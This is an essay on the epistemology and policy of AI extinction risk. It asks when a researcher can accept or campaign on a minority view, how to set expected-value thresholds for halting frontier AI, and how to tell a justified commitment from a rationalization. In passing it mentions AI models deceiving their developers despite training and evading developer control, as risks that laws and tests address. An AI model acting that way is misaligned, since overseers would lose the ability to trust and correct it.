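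Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, disagreed about it. Soares had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction, but the friend thought even the milder bill they wrote had been slightly too controversial to survive. Soares thought it had failed to get its message across, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, and asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose that.

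A more explicit bill might well have lost by more. Soares recalls thinking so at the time, though he admits that this could be hindsight. His stronger point is that legislators needed to know how much danger the bill's drafters expected. A legislator who thinks she is regulating an ordinary industry may find annual reports sufficient. If the drafters expect extinction and don't tell her, she can't judge whether the reports are enough, or whether she agrees with the drafters about the danger.

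## Do these distinctions justify pressing for laws on the strength of a minority view?

Suppose Nadia tells a legislator that she gives M a probability of about 15%, and the legislator asks why anyone should write a law on that basis. She can't reply that she endorses M, because Fleisher holds that people should rely on their beliefs and credences, rather than their endorsements, when betting, engineering or advising governments.

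His reason is that beliefs and credences respond only to evidence, while endorsement also responds to inquisitive reasons. The neglect of M may be a good reason for Nadia to study it, but not for a government to act on it. If half of M's defenders stopped defending it, her inquisitive reason for defending it would get stronger, while the case for a law would stay the same or get weaker. A legislature that followed endorsements would favor some claims because few experts believed them.

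The limit also makes endorsement safer. Researchers can commit themselves to improbable theories because the commitment stays inside research, where colleagues will attack it and a mistake usually does little harm. Fleisher also thinks a researcher like Marshall can be justified in risking his career on an improbable theory because of what the field stands to learn, but that outside inquiry, in journalism for instance, such a risk requires strong evidence. Someone who presses for a law mostly puts other people at risk.

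The promise of research into M doesn't justify a halt either. Cohen's distinction might support one, because practical reasons can bear on whether to accept a claim.

### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when they have enough to accept it. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how much they need depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question that way.

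Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Daniel Steel's *Acceptance, Values, and Inductive Risk* (2013) defends it using Cohen's account of acceptance, and Elliott and Willmes's *Cognitive Attitudes and Values in Science* (2012) argues that separating belief from acceptance helps to show where values belong in science. A poison is no more likely to be in the drug because it is deadly, so its deadliness can't affect what a chemist should believe, but it can affect whether she should take the poison's absence for granted.

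This supports less than Nadia might hope, because a legislature can refuse to take it for granted that M is false without taking it for granted that M is true. McKaughan and Elliott (2015), in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, borrow a similar example from Keith Frankish. You believe that the gun in your desk is unloaded, and somebody offers you a small sum to point it at a person you love and pull the trigger. You would refuse, because you wouldn't rely on your belief with so much at stake. But you haven't accepted that the gun is loaded, since you wouldn't count on it to stop a bear that came through the door.

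### Deriving the threshold

How likely M has to be before a legislature should act on it depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of M, *C* the cost of a halt that turns out to have been needless, and *D* the cost of failing to halt if M is true. Halting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and not halting has an expected loss of *p* × *D*. Halting is therefore better if *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

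*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

Nadia's credence of 0.15 is high enough only if a missed halt is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a needless one. If *C* is 1 and *D* is 19, for example, the threshold is 0.05, and her credence exceeds it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, well above her credence.

Extinction is far worse than a delay in technology, but the threshold can still be high enough to divide forecasters. Suppose a ten-year halt postpones medical advances that would have saved five million lives a year. The halt would then lead to 50 million deaths, while extinction would kill eight billion people. Those 50 million deaths occur even if M is true, so *D* is eight billion less 50 million, and the threshold is about 0.006, or 0.6%. If the forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave M roughly the same probability as extinction, the median AI expert (3%) should support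 a halt and the median superforecaster (0.38%) should not.

Opponents can dispute how the harms compare. They may think a needless halt would be almost as bad as failing to impose a necessary one if they believe that enforcing a halt could start a war between nuclear powers or give a few governments permanent control over computing.

The threshold also separates Nadia from the engineer who half-suspects that LeCun is right. Suppose he has a credence of 0.15 that AI is harmless and wants to repeal safety rules. Repeal would save companies some paperwork if he is right, but it could contribute to a catastrophe if he is wrong. If keeping unnecessary rules does 1 unit of harm and repealing necessary ones does 19, he needs a credence above 0.95 to justify repeal. He could accept or endorse his claim as easily as she could hers, so the difference between them comes entirely from the harms at stake.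 If he thinks that slower AI means millions of avoidable deaths, his figures change, and the two of them have to argue about whether he is right about those deaths.

### Would the law work?

The calculation so far assumes that a halt would prevent extinction, which doesn't follow from M. If M is true, an enforced halt is necessary for survival, but it may not be enough. Somebody could believe M and still expect the agreement to collapse after ten years and everyone to die.

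Let *q* be the chance that the law prevents extinction if M is true. Suppose the law does 1 unit of harm in every case and preventing extinction does 20 units of good. The law is then worthwhile if *p* × *q* × 20 is more than 1. If the law is certain to work, *p* has to be above 0.05, the same threshold as before. At Nadia's credence, *q* has to be above one third. A single country's ban would be unlikely to reach that, because developers could train their models elsewhere. If they moved to places with weaker safeguards, the law could make extinction more likely, and then no credence in M would justify it.

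Accepting M can also lead legislators to choose the wrong law, just as accepting early arrival led Nadia to the wrong project. Suppose a strict halt costs 1 and is certain to work, while a looser one costs 0.3 and has an 80% chance of working. At a credence of 0.15, the strict halt is worth 0.15 × 20 − 1 = 2, and the looser one is worth 0.15 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.3 = 2.1. If the legislators take M to be true, they value the two at 19 and 15.7 and choose the strict halt. They should use M's probability instead, even if the people who drafted the laws took M as a premise. *Inductive Risk* notes that Isaac Levi, replying to Rudner's argument, likewise distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on the basis of it.

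### Who supplies the probability?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. That would suit Nadia, who could tell the legislator "15%" and let him decide whether that is high enough to act on. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is, and has therefore judged that her grounds for it are good enough.

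Douglas shows in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* how early such decisions arise. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancer makes strict regulation more likely. One re-evaluation, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

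Researchers who test AI models face similar choices, because they often can't tell whether a model that gave a false answer was deceiving anyone or was just wrong. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of error in making such choices. But legislators may then count the same consequences a second time. Suppose a cautious researcher thinks a risk is 5% but reports 15%, because missing a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, a legislator has decided to support a law if the risk is above 10%. The law passes, but the legislator would have rejected it if the researcher had reported 5%.

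Nobody can remove all such judgements from research, but Nadia can avoid adding to them. She should report the credence she would bet on, explain which doubtful cases affected it, and leave the extra caution to whoever sets the threshold.

Nadia should also be careful with the word "endorse", because she can't endorse M in Hugh Lacey's sense. Lacey, whose account McKaughan and Elliott summarise, uses the word for a much stronger attitude, which applies when scientists advise on the risks of putting research to use. Someone who endorses a claim in this sense thinks the evidence for it is so strong that nobody should challenge the legitimacy of acting on the claim.

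### The objection from legitimacy

Some critics would reject a law based on Nadia's 15% even if the arithmetic favoured it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) don't object to private decision makers using forecasts of extinction, so they could accept Nadia using one to choose her career. But they hold that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. Political philosophers call this requirement public justification.

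Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give a sceptic good grounds for trusting any particular estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' judgement, and their record on ordinary questions does little to show whether they can be trusted on this one. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

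They also worry about applying the expected-value rule to such figures, because with billions of lives at stake even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. Their arithmetic is right, since 1% is above the threshold of 0.006.

The objection is strong against a law that assumes M, since most relevant experts reject M. It is weaker against a law based on the claim that M might well be true, because that claim is harder to reject reasonably. Doing nothing also depends on a belief that reasonable people can reject, namely that the danger is negligible. If a government lets companies train systems that might kill everyone, it exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but governments often put it on those who create a risk. For example, a company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

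Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that if forecasts about AI are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they can't be confident of that claim either.

### Precaution and common ground

Institutions differ in which mistakes they try hardest to avoid. Douglas observes that emergency rooms treat many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, so that they don't miss one who is. Courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. A halt on frontier training resembles both cases, because it is meant to prevent deaths but also coerces people who may have done nothing dangerous.

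Supporters of a halt can appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Extinction would be irreversible, but the principle leaves open whether a halt would be cost-effective, and a credence of 0.15 is far short of certainty. Stronger versions would prohibit anything that might cause a disaster. Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation has risks too, so these versions would prohibit every option, including doing nothing.

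Some campaigners try to shift the burden of proof without relying on M. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. People can sign that without believing extinction is likely, but they have to think the lack of a consensus is a good enough reason to stop, which again depends on what would be lost by stopping. A consensus requirement would also let a worried minority keep the ban in place for as long as it stayed worried, even if it was wrong.

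Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reader who objected to their essay agrees, but adds that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. This addition is sensible and gives Nadia a standard she can share with people who think M is absurd.

### When one person can act for everyone

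When a few people believe the majority has missed a danger, acting without waiting for the rest is risky even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten people could each take an action that would do harm, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Whether the action happens depends on the most enthusiastic person, who has probably overestimated its benefits.

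One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Plenty of other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to do it, and the rabbits became the country's most hated pests.

A legislature is less exposed to this problem because one enthusiast can't pass a law. If the same ten people vote and six have to approve, the chance that they wrongly go ahead falls to about 0.00015. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) recommend deferring to laws and institutions that prevent lone action, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Nadia follows this advice if she argues for a halt in public and accepts the result, whereas somebody who sabotaged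 a data centre because of M would be going against it.

Real legislators don't judge independently, though. If all ten rely on one adviser, who is wrong one time in ten, the chance of a mistake goes back up to 0.1. A legislature can also act alone. If each of the fifty American states independently had a 2% chance of wrongly passing a law that affects the whole AI industry, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. Campaigners increase the danger when they look for the most receptive state.

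Nadia can also use the curse to argue for regulation. AI companies decide separately whether their next system is safe enough to train. If it isn't, the most optimistic company may train it anyway, and so decide for everyone. A binding law would take that decision away from the company.

An international agreement has the opposite problem. Suppose ten countries must all ratify a treaty that would do good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. The treaty then has about a 65% chance of failing. Requiring unanimous consent could therefore block a necessary halt as well as a needless one.

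*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record doesn't support the case against lone action, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. That is a reason not to condemn every bold act, but the record is less reassuring about extinction, because it can only include mistakes that humanity survived.

### A disclosure law and a binding halt

The laws American states have passed so far require much less than Nadia's halt. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened registration for developers on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney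 general announced an enforcement unit a week later.

The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is that a model evades its developer's control.

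A legislator can vote for this reporting law without having an opinion on M. She needs to think that a frontier model might contribute to the deaths of fifty people, that reports would help the state respond, and that the benefit is worth the paperwork.

To vote for a binding halt, she must give M a probability above her threshold. She must also think that governments would agree to the halt and enforce it, and that it would prevent extinction rather than just postpone it. If she takes public justification seriously, she must be able to defend the halt to people who reject M. The international agreement proposed in 2025, the published position closest to M, shows how much a halt would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit some research. No government has adopted anything like it.

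To compare the two kinds of law with invented figures, suppose a halt causes a loss of 1 and, if M is true, has an even chance of preventing a loss of 20. A disclosure law has a net benefit of 0.01 whether or not M is true, because it helps prevent lesser accidents. If M is true, it also adds two percentage points to the chance of an effective halt later, which is worth 0.02 × (20 − 1) = 0.38.

| Credence in M | Value of disclosure law | Value of binding halt |
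|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

All three people in the table have a reason to support disclosure, but only the one with Nadia's credence has a reason to support the halt. For her, disclosure achieves much less than the halt would. She can work for disclosure alongside sceptics, as long as she doesn't let them think it is all she wants.

Some measures fall in between. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's governor said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Someone sure that M is false could support such a requirement if she thinks a developer might one day have to shut down a system quickly.

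Disclosure could also help people find out how likely M is, and the case for pursuing a hypothesis does support gathering that kind of information. New York's law does this badly, because it exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials will see the reports, but outside researchers may not. If the state later proposes stricter rules, the public may be unable to check the evidence for them. Nadia could press for a law that requires the reports to be published with sensitive details removed. That would give both her and people who reject M a better chance of discovering if they are wrong.

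## How can one tell a justified commitment from a rationalization?

Published incident reports would help Nadia discover that she is wrong about M only if she was willing to treat them as evidence against it. A sceptical colleague might doubt that she would. When he shows her evidence that M is false, she answers that she never said she believed it. When he points out that most experts reject M, she says this is why somebody should work on it. When one of her projects fails, she says researchers should stick with a theory through setbacks. He suspects she is just attached to M, but she can reply that, according to Fleisher, even a researcher's own motivation can be a good reason for endorsement.

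Each of these answers can be right, but together they would let her continue no matter what happened, and an astrologer could use most of them. Her colleague can establish his charge without finding a mistake in Cohen, Laudan or Fleisher, by showing that she would have done the same if she had never read them.

### Reasons found afterwards

According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis's *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2016), people rationalize when something that isn't good evidence for a conclusion makes them favour it and then biases their search for reasons. In one of their examples, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, so she tells herself that he is a fool, that his papers were wet last week and that everyone keeps extra change. She would have thought it plainly wrong for somebody else to keep the money. On their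 account, people can rationalize an acceptance as well as a belief, so Nadia could still be rationalizing even though she doesn't believe M.

Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion isn't always a fault. If ice-cream manufacturers publish a study claiming that ice cream prolongs life, you can reasonably assume it is flawed and then look for the flaw. People can also start with a bad motive and later find good reasons that replace it. Nadia may have drafted her resignation letter out of boredom, but if she now has reasons for leaving and would stay if they turned out to be wrong, she is no longer rationalizing.

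Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions. Would the person be about as confident if the reasons she gives had not been available? Would she have thought those reasons good enough if she had no preference? Answering yes to the first and no to the second suggests rationalization but doesn't prove it, since a biased person sometimes finds excellent reasons.

But Nadia has to imagine the answers, and her bias can affect what she imagines. People tend to see less bias in themselves than in others, and someone who looks for it and finds none may become more confident than before. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements as much as it affected other people's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as others to go on to endorse general principles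 that fitted those judgements, so reading Bratman may just give Nadia better material for rationalizing.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider a defence much like Fleisher's, that a field benefits from passionate advocates of unlikely views. They grant this but think the harms are greater. Rationalizers become overconfident, and nobody can usefully criticise their reasons, because when one reason fails they look for another. This is a serious problem for Fleisher's argument, which depends on advocates having productive debates. If Nadia really stays in AI safety for her friends, her colleagues can refute everything she says without affecting her commitment.

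### Can rationalizing be useful?

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalizing is often rational. People act, make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. Suppose an infant pulls back from a drop by instinct, with no belief about heights. If it then concludes that it pulled back because it believed heights are dangerous, it is wrong about its reason but has gained a true belief. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". Natural selection, experience and other people have shaped our instincts, habits and norms, so we can learn from the actions these produce. He claims only that rationalizing is useful on average.

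Nadia can learn something from her resignation letter in this way, since it probably shows that she wants to leave her job. But her urge to work on AI safety is poor evidence about M, because neither human instincts nor her friends' norms reflect a history of extinctions caused by AI. The infant's instinct, by contrast, reflects a long history of animals falling or not falling.

### Arguing a side that chance has picked

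Someone who accepts a claim is supposed to hold back the effects of her belief while, on Soter's account, the belief keeps following the evidence. Debating competitions are a good place to test whether people can do this, because the organisers assign sides at random.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The debaters learned which side they would argue, prepared for 15 minutes and then answered questions just before speaking, with prizes for accuracy. They estimated how likely it was that factual statements helpful to one side were true. For a debate on free movement in the European Union, one statement was that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. The debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion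 would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters arguing for the motion rated statements that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap on facts was 5.1 points and the gap in confidence was 7.9. At the two online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate gap on facts remained when the researchers asked again on the second day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The more experienced debaters had less than half the gap on facts but just as large a gap in confidence.

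So acceptance does affect belief, though not by much. The effect was only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. The two sides moved about equally, so each moved by roughly 3.6 points. But shifts of this size could take Nadia from a credence of 0.15 past the 0.18 she needed to justify nine more years in her career, even if she learned nothing about M. Adding 3.6 points takes her to almost 0.19. If the shift instead multiplies her odds by the same factor as a move from 50% to 53.6%, she reaches 0.17, and a second such shift takes her to 0.19.

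The debaters probably knew little about most of these facts, so their opinions were easy to move. Just before the debates, the side they were arguing had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities. Nadia has thought hard about M, and her opinion may be harder to move. But she would argue for the same side for years, while debaters get a new side at random in each round. The researchers found that debaters persuaded themselves partly by thinking of more arguments for their own side and not correcting for the imbalance, and thinking of such arguments is a campaigner's job. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side also got higher scores, so a campaign that promotes its most persuasive speakers may be promoting the ones who have persuaded themselves.

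### Essays against one's own view

According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their own views and often reduce the discomfort by changing those views. On the usual version, the effect is strongest when they have acted freely, since they can't blame anyone else. This suggests that Nadia might be less likely to rationalize if her employer told her what to say.

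Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories. They recruited 4,898 participants and analysed data from 3,822. Some students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees, after being reminded that they could refuse. The experimenter simply told others to write the same arguments, and the rest wrote about other policies.

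The reminder made no difference. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, the students who got it averaged 2.60 and those who didn't averaged 2.66. But both groups supported the policy more than the students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14.

Critics objected that the comparison was weak because even the students without the reminder felt fairly free. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agree that this is a reason for caution, but add that nine earlier studies reported even more freedom in the equivalent group and still claimed to find the effect. Most earlier studies of this kind also had fewer than 25 people in each group. The replication doesn't refute the whole theory of dissonance, and the researchers don't say that it does.

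An assigned script may therefore influence Nadia as much as one she chose. The students may simply have found their own arguments persuasive, which can be reasonable if they had never thought of a case for higher fees. But they still strongly opposed higher fees afterwards, and because the researchers measured their attitudes straight away, the experiment can't show what years of campaigning would do.

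### Is it hard to stop once you have started?

In 1976, Barry Staw reported an experiment in which students played a manager deciding how to invest a company's money. He found that they put more into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to replicate Staw's experiment, lists one mixed result and one failure. The failed attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found that its 365 participants invested more in projects that looked more promising. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. These experiments don't show that Nadia would keep wasting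 years on AI safety just because she had already wasted some. They also don't show that leaving would be easy, since nobody in them risked an income or a circle of friends.

Other people may also reward her for staying. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the Course*) found that people put more trust in decision-makers who stick to a course of action despite poor prospects. A campaigner who announces that M now looks less likely could lose her supporters' trust by doing the right thing. She would be wise to tell them at the start what would make her stop.

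### Five tests

Nadia can't find out what she would have done without the boredom and the friends, but she can make it harder for herself to rationalize from now on. The distinctions she relies on suggest five questions she should be able to answer.

1. **For which task does she accept M, and where does she not rely on it?** Bratman's acceptance belongs to a context. "While I draft the inspection rules" is a good answer. "In my work" isn't, because her work includes deciding whether the work is worth doing. If she relies on M in every decision, she is treating it as a belief.

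2. **Has she recorded her credence separately, and does it move with the evidence?** If acceptance and belief are different attitudes, her credence should be free to fall while she goes on using M as a premise. She should write the figure down before she starts arguing for M, and give someone else a copy. In the one-year trial, she has a 0.29 chance of ending with a credence of 0.41 and a 0.71 chance of ending with 0.04, and the average is about 0.15, where she started. She can never expect the evidence to raise her credence on average. If the figure rises after every result for three years, either the news really has been bad or she is persuading herself.

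3. **Has she written down a finding that would end the commitment?** People pursue a theory for what the work may yield, so they should be able to say when it has failed. This matters even more for endorsement, because an endorser is supposed to withstand some bad results. She must also have a good chance of seeing the finding if M is false. Suppose that in the one-year plan her chance of seeing it is only 10% if M is false and zero if M is true. The plan is then worth about −1.7, not much better than the −2.5 she gets by committing herself to ten years at the start. "I'll stop when everyone agrees that AI is safe" is a condition of this kind.

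4. **Would she allow the same reasoning for an equally improbable rival view?** The definitions of acceptance, pursuit and endorsement don't mention AI or extinction. If a credence of 0.15 and a shortage of researchers justify her in working on M, they also justify an engineer who gives 0.15 to the claim that AI is harmless and wants to investigate that. She can still object to what he does, but she has to point to a relevant difference, such as the damage he would do if he were wrong.

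5. **Does her case survive if she replaces "I accept M" with "I think M has a 15% chance of being true"?** Someone who accepts a claim leaves her doubts out of her reasoning, and this puts them back. "I accept M, so I'm spending a year on ways to correct misaligned models" is just as sensible after the change. "I accept M, so anyone who votes against a halt is voting for extinction" isn't. When colleagues need a shared premise, she can apply the test to the decision to adopt it: "There's a 15% chance that someone will need these rules, and our parts have to fit together, so we'll draft them as if M were true."

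### Two Nadias and an engineer

Imagine that in January Nadia gives a sceptical former colleague a note with her credence in M, 0.15. She writes that she will spend a year testing whether methods for correcting misaligned models keep working as the models get more capable, and that she will return to her old job if they do. On Thursdays she helps draft inspection rules, and for that work she takes M for granted. In spring one of the methods fails and her credence rises to 0.20. In autumn a better method works on every model she can access, and her credence falls to 0.10. She leaves in December, as she said she would. She has also encouraged the engineer to spend a year looking for evidence that AI is harmless, on the same conditions.

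Another Nadia has the same job and friends, and also says 15% when people ask, but she never wrote the figure down. She says that M looks more likely when a method fails, and also when a better one works, because success will encourage companies to carry on. She says she would stop if it became clear that AI was safe. She thinks it is irresponsible of the engineer to disregard the experts. If somebody asks her to argue for a halt from a probability of 15%, she talks about how little time is left.

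She may be sincere, but the reasons she gives don't control what she does, so her colleague is right to think she is rationalizing.

Some failures matter less than others. If she argued only from her 15% and never used M as a premise, she wouldn't need to name a context and could drop the word "accept". Having no usable stopping condition is much worse, because she would have no way to find out that she should leave.

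The engineer can pass too. He assumes that AI is harmless while he works out how to build data centres faster, and keeps a record of his credence. He also needs to write down what would change his mind. It would be too late to help if he waited for AI to cause a catastrophe, so he needs an earlier sign, such as a model that keeps deceiving its developers despite their best efforts to train it not to.

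His answer to the last question depends on what he wants to do. If he thinks there's a 15% chance that AI is harmless, he can reasonably study whether safety rules prevent any accidents. But that chance doesn't justify repealing the rules if wrongly repealing them would do far more damage than wrongly keeping them.

Many people who act on the dismissive view never state it. A manager who says he just builds products may be assuming in every decision that nothing will go badly wrong. He should have to answer the same questions as Nadia.

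### Careful, sincere and wrong

Nadia could pass all five tests and still be badly mistaken about M, because the tests check whether her commitment fits her credence, not whether her credence is reasonable. If the evidence supports a credence of only 0.02, the expected value of the one-year plan is about −2.1, not the +2.39 she calculated, even if she follows the plan exactly.

Nadia's credence of 0.15 could be wrong because of something she rationalized long ago. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that Dana, who has rationalized keeping $20, later sees Julio keep extra change from a café. She reasons fairly that since it was all right for her to keep the money, it must be all right for him. Nadia may likewise reason carefully from a credence she reached partly because she wanted to agree with her friends.

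Biases that each seem small can also add up. Suppose she reaches M in four steps: more capable systems will be misaligned, developers will fail to correct them, the result will be extinction, and only an enforced halt would prevent it. If she gives each step a probability of 0.62, assuming the earlier ones hold, M has a probability of 0.62⁴, or about 0.15. If each figure is ten percentage points too high, the result should be 0.52⁴, or about 0.07.

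Nadia can partly protect herself against rationalization by letting other people check her figures. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest writing in dialogue with a respected opponent and being open about which conclusions one would rather not reach. Nadia could write next to her credence that she would hate to learn that M is false, because she would then have to leave her friends. Her colleague would then know which of her judgements to check most carefully.

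People can fail the tests without rationalizing, too. Someone who acts in an emergency has no time to write a note, and someone with long experience may be right to trust a judgement she can't explain. (The second excuse is hard to use for M, since nobody has experience of extinction.)

Nadia's colleague also has to be careful about accusing her of rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that calling other people's reasons rationalizations can itself be a way to rationalize not listening to them. If he shows that she would campaign for a halt whatever the evidence, he has a good reason not to treat her commitment as evidence for M, but he still has to answer her arguments.
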